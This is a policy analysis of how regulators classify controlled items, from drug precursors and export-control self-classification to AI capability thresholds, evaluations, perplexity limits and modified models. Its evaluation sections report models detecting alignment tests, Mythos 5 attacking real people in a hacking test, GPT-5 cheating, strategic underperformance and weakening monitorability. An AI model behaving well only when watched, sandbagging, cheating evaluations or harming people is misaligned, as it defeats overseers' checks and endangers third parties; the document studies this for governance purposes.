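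The larger series consists of an acid and eight of its esters, the compounds it forms with alcohols. The other consists of seven esters of a similar acid that was already on the list. Both series are batches of individual entries, since each has a fixed number of members. Customs services can add the 16 names to a database without structural matching, but they will have to add more if the Commission lists further relatives. INCB also keeps a surveillance list of unscheduled chemicals, with wider definitions that include common derivatives. Those definitions are closer to class entries, but the surveillance list does not place the chemicals under treaty control.

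Even with group listing, a government still has to put the new substances into its own law and licensing system, and someone has to add their spectra to the libraries of portable detectors. International HS codes for them could not take effect before 2028. Many governments already struggle with the paperwork. INCB reports that only 81 of the convention's 191 member states sent it their annual precursor data on time in 2024.

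INCB knows of no legitimate use or regular trade for any of these 16 chemicals, so an officer who holds a drum labelled with one of their names is very unlikely to be delaying an honest business. This makes broad control easier to justify here than for a family that includes ordinary industrial chemicals. The EU may soon change its own rules. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's two existing laws on drug precursors (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2025).

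Because these substances have no legitimate market, few sellers will declare them by their real names on a customs form. Officials may learn more from the pattern of trade than from the declared chemical. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), by NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, examined shipments to Mexico between January 2020 and April 2026. Total volume was roughly stable, but the routes, companies and types of chemical changed a great deal. The institute recommends simple checks for warning signs such as an unusual pairing of sender and receiver, or a link to a known trafficker.

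These checks can pick out a suspicious drum regardless of its label, but they also produce false alarms. The Stimson Center's *US Tariffs (Re)Take Center Stage* points out that companies evading tariffs also mislabel goods, use front companies and send shipments through third countries. Some of the drums that officers open because of an odd route will therefore contain an ordinary solvent sent that way to reduce the duty.

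## How accurate is self-classification?

Border checks start from what the shipper declares, and the shipper has usually classified the goods itself. No government appears to have measured how often exporters get export control classifications wrong. The available evidence suggests that known mistakes come more from carelessness than deceit, and that government departments also disagree about difficult products. There is no measured error rate for AI developers either, only a few public disputes.

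### What governments have counted

The main text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives a figure of about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. It doesn't give the number of classification requests or how often officials rejected the entry an applicant had proposed.

Even that share would be hard to interpret. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a proposal to let AI models do this work, notes that the items needing a classification are rarer or more ambiguous than typical ones. So the share would probably overstate the error rate for ordinary goods. It would also miss companies that are confident but wrong, because they don't ask for a classification.

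A government can avoid both problems by checking a random sample. Australia does this for imports. According to the Australian Border Force's *Goods Compliance Update* (2025), officials checked 6,434 lines from import declarations in the year to June 2025 and found some kind of error in 32% of them. They recorded 444 tariff classification errors, or about seven per 100 lines. A year earlier they recorded 117 in a sample of almost the same size. Some of the increase may come from a change in what the officials looked for, since importers probably didn't become nearly four times worse at classifying goods in a year.

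Seven per 100 is only a loose guide to self-classification under export controls, because every import needs one of thousands of tariff codes, whereas most exporters only have to recognise that no control entry covers their product. Australia also used to check a small sample of export declarations, but the Freight & Trade Alliance's *Compliance Monitoring & Reporting Clarifications* (2026) reports that it has suspended this. Australian officials consulted nine other countries and found that none runs a comparable statistical programme.

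*外為法違反事案の分析結果について* (2025), by Japan's trade ministry (METI), analyses the causes of known violations in cases the ministry closed in the year to March 2025. Classification failures were the main cause in 52% of cases. In 32% of cases the company had never classified the item or had assumed it was uncontrolled, in 15% it had misjudged the item or misread the law, and in 5% it had copied another firm's mistake. Only 2% of the violations were deliberate. In one typical case, a maker discontinued an uncontrolled product, and the exporter shipped a substitute with similar performance without checking whether it was controlled.

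These are shares of violations, so they don't show how many classifications were wrong. The 2% is probably too low, because a company that breaks the law on purpose tries to hide it. Customs officers uncovered 59% of the cases and the companies themselves 30%. Companies that had registered an internal compliance programme with the ministry found 61% of their cases themselves, compared with 17% for the rest. This partly supports the fourth view, although companies that register a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

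METI also inspects companies that are not under suspicion. It carried out 86 such inspections in the same year, nearly all at companies with a registered programme, and 78% ended with written findings, according to METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について* (2025). Twenty-five comments concerned classification, though most of the findings were about other matters, such as checks on customers. One recurring problem was that companies accepted a maker's classification form without looking at the reasoning behind it.

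### When officials disagree

The best American figures are about 25 years old, and the government has since rewritten much of both the Commerce and State Department control lists. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined 12,457 classification requests that Commerce completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001. Companies were supposed to rule out State Department control before sending Commerce a request. Commerce told the company that State controlled the product in 89 cases, and the two departments reached that conclusion together in 12 more. At least 101 requests, or 0.8%, had therefore gone to the wrong department.

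The true figure was probably higher, since Commerce consulted State and Defense on only 40 requests and decided the rest alone. GAO found that Commerce had classified several products as its own even though State controlled them, including equipment for analysing missile flight tests. Commerce rejected GAO's findings and denied misclassifying anything.

One of the disputed products was a device for detecting explosives. A company asked Commerce for a classification and received one that let it export the device to most countries without a licence. A competitor was losing business because it was selling the same device abroad under State Department licences, which took longer. The competitor complained to State, which ruled that the device was on its list. The first company had followed the fourth view by asking about a doubtful case, but Commerce gave it the wrong answer.

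State also made mistakes. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001) identified at least two cases in which State, without consulting the other departments, wrongly decided which department controlled a product, costing the exporters money.

State decided 802 questions of this kind between October 1997 and May 2001. When Commerce and Defense both advised it, they contradicted each other 35% of the time. These were hard cases, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary goods, but it does suggest a limit on how accurate anyone could be. If departments with technical staff disagree this often, an exporter will sometimes be "wrong" only because of which department made the final decision.

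Part of the trouble was that the departments applied different rules. Some missile-related items appeared on both lists, and GAO found in 2001 that Commerce and State disagreed about who should control them. Commerce thought State should control such an item only if it was specifically designed or modified for military use, but State disagreed. In 2007, GAO was still warning Congress that unclear boundaries let exporters, rather than the government, determine which restrictions applied.

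### Keysight's radar-testing software

The electronics company Keysight Technologies sold a program called Signal Studio for Multi-Emitter Scenario Generation. Engineers use it to test radar by generating many radio signals at once, imitating the threats the radar would face in electronic warfare. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Keysight believed the program fell under Commerce's rules and was only lightly controlled.

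On 9 November 2017 the State Department told Keysight that it might have misclassified the program and recommended requesting an official determination. Keysight requested one but kept exporting while it waited. The dispute seems to have been about what the program was for, not about a measurable limit like a camera's frame rate. State placed it in paragraph XI(a) of the Munitions List, which covers military electronics. Keysight appealed and lost, as Export Compliance Daily (2021) reports.

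By then Keysight had exported the program 24 times to 17 countries, between December 2015 and April 2018. Torres Trade Law's *ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* lists 13 charges over exports to China and two over exports to Russia, both countries closed to American military goods. Keysight disclosed the exports, cooperated with the investigation and settled in August 2021. The State Department suspended $2.5 million of the $6.6 million penalty, which Keysight could spend on compliance improvements. The company also had to appoint a special compliance officer under a three-year agreement, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

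The original classification may well have been an honest mistake, as the law firm GW Thompson Law describes it. The exports after November 2017 are harder to call an honest mistake, because Keysight knew by then that the department in charge of the Munitions List had doubts. Keysight could have stopped shipping until it had an answer, though it would have lost several months' sales.

### Which way the errors lean

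Honest errors could in principle wrongly include a product or wrongly exclude it. The most common one in Japan's figures is failing to classify a product at all, which can only lead to wrong exclusion because the company then treats the product as uncontrolled. Motivated errors usually lead to wrong exclusion too, because the company may lose the sale if it needs a licence.

Penalties are supposed to correct this, but they work only if violations come to light. Keysight's penalty comes to $275,000 per export. If the government discovered one in ten such exports, a company could expect to pay about $27,500 for each one it made, which may be less than the profit on the sale. (The calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation.)

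Recent American penalties are much larger, but many have little to do with classification. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Its largest cases in 2025 and early 2026 involved sales to companies on a restricted list.

Governments punish exporters who wrongly classify a controlled product as uncontrolled but rarely punish the opposite mistake, so a cautious exporter has a reason to classify a doubtful product as controlled. Some exporters do this to save effort. METI describes a company that used a general export licence for goods that qualified for a low-value exemption, so that its staff did not have to work out whether the exemption applied. Over-classification hardly appears in enforcement data because it does not break the main rule.

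Applying for a licence it doesn't need still delays an American exporter, by 62 days on average going by the 2025 figures. Uncertainty about who controls a product can also cause delays. GAO described a company that could not compete for a significant contract in China because it had been waiting more than a year for State to decide which department controlled its product. State generally treats a product as under its control until it decides otherwise, and American law bars most exports of State-controlled goods to China. State eventually ruled that Commerce controlled the product.

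### A complaint about an OpenAI model

Miller & Chevalier lists software among the harder items for exporters to classify. AI developers have to classify software by what it can do, and they also write the categories themselves.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but adopted the classification as a precaution because it could not rule the level out. If the classification was wrong, OpenAI had included a model that did not belong in the category.

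Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, which holds large developers to their published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

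OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cybersecurity ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI may have meant this all along. But Keysight could not have settled its dispute by clarifying the Munitions List. A developer that writes the categories, classifies its own model and interprets the resulting duties can accept a strict classification without giving up much, because it can still read the duties narrowly. The complaint would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had published its clarification well before it had a model the clarification applied to.

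This dispute doesn't show how often developers misjudge their models. Calculating an error rate requires knowing the correct classification for each model, and the tests that might establish it are themselves disputed. Public complaints aren't a representative sample of errors either. Outsiders can compare a published classification with a published framework, as the Midas Project did, but they would struggle to spot a model that a company had wrongly placed below a threshold, particularly if the company never released it.

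### Proposals for outside checks

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found certain kinds of imminent risk, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

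Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A judge would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

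The government would have to show that harm was imminent before it could block a model. Developers restrict their own models on much weaker evidence. OpenAI, for example, restricted GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. A model that a company had placed one category too low might pose a serious risk without meeting the government's test. Evaluators could still find the mistake, but the government could not block the model on that basis.

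Anthropic's draft AI bill would override some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and left out some things it would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that when a company circulates a bill, it shows what it is asking for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates criticised it.

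The ban on payment by results removes the crudest incentive to please the developer, but evaluators can still hope to be hired again next year unless someone other than the developer chooses them. Licensing would go further than the draft's registration, because officials could refuse a licence to an unqualified evaluator and withdraw one from an evaluator that kept missing things. The Japanese inspections suggest that evaluators should also redo at least some of the tests. A company that signs a maker's form without reading it adds no information, and an evaluator that only reviews a developer's own results could add almost none.

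Official testing avoids the problem of who pays, but the American export record shows that it can be slow. Commerce met its 14-day deadline for only 13% of the requests that GAO examined, and the median request took 39 days. Officials blamed staff shortages and incomplete applications. If AI companies had to wait for an official result before each release, they would press for a deadline, and testers would then have to miss it or approve models they had not finished testing.

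Penalties cost a government less than testing every model, but they depend on detecting violations and on clear duties. OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework shows the problem with unclear duties, since a court may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule that can reasonably be read in two ways. A law that penalises only wrongly leaving a model out of a class would encourage developers to over-classify, although they can reduce the burden of doing so if they also decide what each category requires.

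Random checks of exporters' classifications would add little expense to any of these remedies. If officials reclassified 1,000 randomly chosen products and disagreed with the exporter on 5%, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. The sample would have to include products that exporters had declared uncontrolled, and officials would have to record errors in both directions. There are too few advanced AI models for a sample like this to be useful, but few enough that an outside evaluator could retest every one that a developer had placed just below a threshold.

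## Can evaluations reliably place an AI model in a capability category?

Retesting an AI model that its developer has placed just below a threshold helps only if the second test is better than the first. Two chemists who disagree about a powder can usually find out who is wrong, because the molecule has the same structure in both laboratories. An AI model's weights are just as fixed, but its score also depends on which tasks the testers choose, which tools they give the model, and sometimes whether the model detects that it is being tested.

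Evaluations are fairly good at showing that a model has an ability, since a model that completes a hard task without cheating can do that task. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks an ability. When a model is close to a threshold, evaluations often can't show which side it is on.

### What a score measures

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so an extra point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny improvement or a huge one. Lewis accepts that benchmarks put models in roughly the right order.

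Testers can apply some capability categories just by ranking models. The EU's AI Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so testers mostly need to know which model is better. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress is harder to test because it requires a scale on which twice as much progress has a definite meaning.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the 50% time horizon as a meaningful unit of capability. It is the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, a model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours.

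The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks barely got harder for the systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A law with a ten-minute threshold could easily have put two models of almost equal ability in different categories.

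### Tools and effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measured how much scaffolding affects a model's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering problems. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate almost 40% above that of the strongest model with a basic scaffold. If that is a relative increase, a model that solved 40% of the problems with a basic scaffold would have solved about 56% with a good one. Two competent testers using different scaffolds could then have put the same model on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

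In the past, even the strongest new model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap was narrower in the institute's latest tests, but the institute couldn't tell whether this was because scaffolds had become less important, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold developers hadn't caught up with the new models. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

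Regulators could require every tester to use the same tools and prompts. This would make scores easier to repeat, but an attacker would not have to use the official setup. If someone later wrote a better scaffold, all the testers who had followed the rules would have underestimated the model.

### Two evaluators, two answers

Evaluators can also disagree because they test different kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

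This comparison probably exaggerates how much evaluators disagree about any one model. The longer horizons are estimates based on general ability scores, not METR's direct measurements, and employees' real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. Both sets of figures could be accurate for the work they cover. But a law covering models that can do "ten-hour tasks" would be almost meaningless unless it specified whose tasks.

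Agreeing on the evidence doesn't always settle the question either. In autumn 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the analysis.

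### A threshold inside the margin of error

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling, which is near the middle of that interval.

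To estimate roughly how this affects the classification, assume that the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value and that errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, which suits a multiplier. The natural logarithms of 1.3 and 3 are 0.262 and 1.099.

Midpoint: (0.262 + 1.099) ÷ 2 = 0.680, which corresponds to 1.97 times

Standard deviation: (1.099 − 0.262) ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.213

Distance to the threshold: (ln 2 − 0.680) ÷ 0.213 = 0.06 standard deviations

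In a normal distribution, about 48% of the probability lies above that point. The evidence is therefore almost evenly balanced, and the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. The table gives the central estimate needed to classify a model as over the threshold under three standards of proof.

| Chance of being over the threshold | Estimate needed with METR's uncertainty | Estimate needed with half the uncertainty |
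|---|---|---|
| **At least 1%** | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| **At least 50%** | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| **At least 95%** | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

The 1% row is the precautionary cut-off for a case where a wrong exclusion is 99 times as bad as a wrong inclusion. Between 1.2 and 2.8, a precautionary regulator would restrict the model and one who needed near-certainty would not, given the same report. Halving the uncertainty would narrow this range but not eliminate it, and would take about four times as much data if the measurements were independent. More data might not help much if the experts still disagreed about how to interpret it.

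People read this evidence differently. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had probably already met it. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation. Neither reading is unreasonable at 48%. Anthropic's definition also compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, which may not be the rate METR used. It also requires that AI plausibly be the cause of the speed-up.

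### Running out of hard tasks

To show that a model is below a threshold, testers need tasks that it fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon would probably complete most of the older tasks, so its score on them would show little except that they were too easy for it.

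Harder tasks are expensive, because METR needs to know how long people take to do them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, estimates the cost of having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks:

50 tasks × 2 people × 32 hours = 3,200 hours

The specialists' time alone could easily cost more than $1 million. If the trend continued, the best public models would have a 32-hour horizon about a month after METR's November update and a 128-hour horizon about seven months after that, at which point the new tasks would also be too easy.

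Tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor match for the threat. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, is easiest to use where a computer can mark the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up in the same way. Someone planning an attack or running a research programme has to make many decisions that a computer cannot mark.

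For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they were improving. On evaluation design, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR called "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. These grades are human judgements, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

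Testers can measure the threat more directly by studying how much a model helps real people. UK AISI asked non-experts to write instructions for a biology procedure. Those with access to advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version of those with only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the study could not have shown whether the effect was above or below a threshold of five times the odds. It also measured the instructions people wrote, although the threat depends on whether they could carry out the procedure.

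### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, a figure also reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model wasn't necessarily sure in those cases, and the figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed its behavior.

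An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves well when it has an opportunity to behave badly. A model that identifies a likely test can behave well during it and differently in ordinary use, so the 96% figure directly weakens the evidence from good alignment results. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something at all, and identifying a test can't give it an ability it lacks. The figure therefore barely affects high capability scores, and it weakens low ones only if the model also deliberately underperforms.

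Bad behaviour in an alignment test is informative even if the model thought it was in a simulation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recommends treating it as important evidence. The paper studied an incident in which an earlier model, during a hacking test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

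Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Counting attacks can't settle this, because either would lead to fewer attacks.

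A model that knows it is being tested could distort an ability test mainly by underperforming on purpose. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously. This result and OpenAI's similar one for GPT-6 Astra show that low scores need checking, but they don't show that many low scores understate a model's ability.

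When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which can make a score too high. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident in the results.

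This kind of check depends on reasoning that a reviewer can read and trust. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A review that finds no problems in a model's reasoning is therefore probably weaker evidence now than it was in 2025.

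### What training compute misses

Measuring training compute avoids most of these problems, because testers don't have to choose tools or tasks and a model can't change the figure by underperforming. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that lawmakers have largely assumed that more pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, is the way to more advanced abilities. He sees growing evidence against this, because companies have turned to methods such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. That extra computing happens after training, so a threshold for training compute doesn't count it.

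Compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to use it more efficiently. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been much higher. The American export entry for model weights starts at 10^26 FLOP, so even with full enforcement it would have missed some of the year's most capable models.

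The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the figures don't show whether any of these models fall below it. But any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated as developers learn to train models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would then take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, just above the EU's threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2027, well below it. The threshold would still cover a large, inefficient model from 2024 that was far less capable than newer ones.

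### OpenAI's case for perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to give a probability to each possible next token. Testers can then show it text that was not in its training data and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower figure means better prediction. Researchers also call this measure the pretraining loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

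GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%.

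On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a wider proposal based on this measure. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that one reason for limiting ability itself is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules.

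Perplexity has advantages for classification. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It covers every token in the test text, so a model can't reach 100% as it can on an exam. Testers measure it on the raw model, before anyone chooses prompts or tools. It should also reflect efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. For that reason, a METR commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers it to compute alone.

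The published data call for some caution because they cover 13 models and a fixed test set from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for changes in how its models split text into tokens.

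Even a perfect measurement would not show where to put a limit. Pretraining results improve predictably as models grow, but researchers still struggle to predict particular abilities, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A regulator could know that the next model would reach a pretraining result of 0.70 without knowing whether it could hack into a bank.

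### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that pretraining loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code.

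Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Faisal's article on the loss curve gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Training compute is a better measure in this respect, at least under the EU's rules, because developers have to count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

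According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. The developer could then avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

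Data on open-weight models, which anyone can download, support the first objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall (interval 35% to 75%), with similar results for code and web text. If this also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for them, particularly if a limit made reinforcement learning the main way to improve.

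Companies would also need a common test. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and in different units, so nobody can compare the heights of their loss curves. An independent body could score every company's raw model on the same secret text. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the difference in units. These steps would make the figures comparable, but they wouldn't stop a company from making its raw model look worse.

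Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it to decide which models need closer examination. If a low loss gives a lower bound on ability, a regulator could presume that any model with a low enough loss belongs in the class and test the others in other ways. The EU already uses compute to make this kind of presumption. A company could still evade the presumption by making its model's loss look worse, so the other tests would have to be good enough to identify such a model.

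Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but evaluators already have problems with each. General ability scores depend on benchmarks that become too easy for newer models, a model may recognise a test of whether it evades monitors, and METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Kaplan also proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies, where they could at least examine the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.

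## Does a fine-tuned, distilled or scaffolded model keep its original's status?

An auditor who examines a model inside a company learns about one set of weights on one date. The following week, the company may fine-tune those weights, distil them into a smaller model or connect them to new tools. Outsiders can do the same with any model whose weights they can download. For chemicals, the OPCW's advisers use the parent structure to determine whether a variant is covered, but AI models have no comparable feature that stays the same in every variant.

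A fine-tuned model usually keeps most of its original's abilities, so it is reasonable to presume that it keeps the original's status too. A distilled model may have acquired many of its original's abilities or very few, so it needs testing. Scaffolding doesn't change the model, but the scaffolded system may be able to do more than earlier tests suggested. Most laws handle all three cases by counting training compute, which often barely changes.

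### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats changes by the original provider differently from changes by anyone else. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model whatever changes the provider makes afterwards. A provider therefore can't remove a model from the systemic-risk class by fine-tuning and renaming it.

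Another firm becomes a provider once its modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute, which the Commission treats as the usual sign of a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that this test applies only to outside firms. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is:

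3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 FLOP

A firm that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model becomes a provider. Because the original was in the class, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities. The firm has to notify the Commission and manage the model's systemic risks, but its documentation only has to cover the modification. A firm that uses 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP has none of these duties.

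The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It also reasons that the original provider can't foresee the risks of modifications above the threshold, which implies that the provider should foresee the risks of smaller ones.

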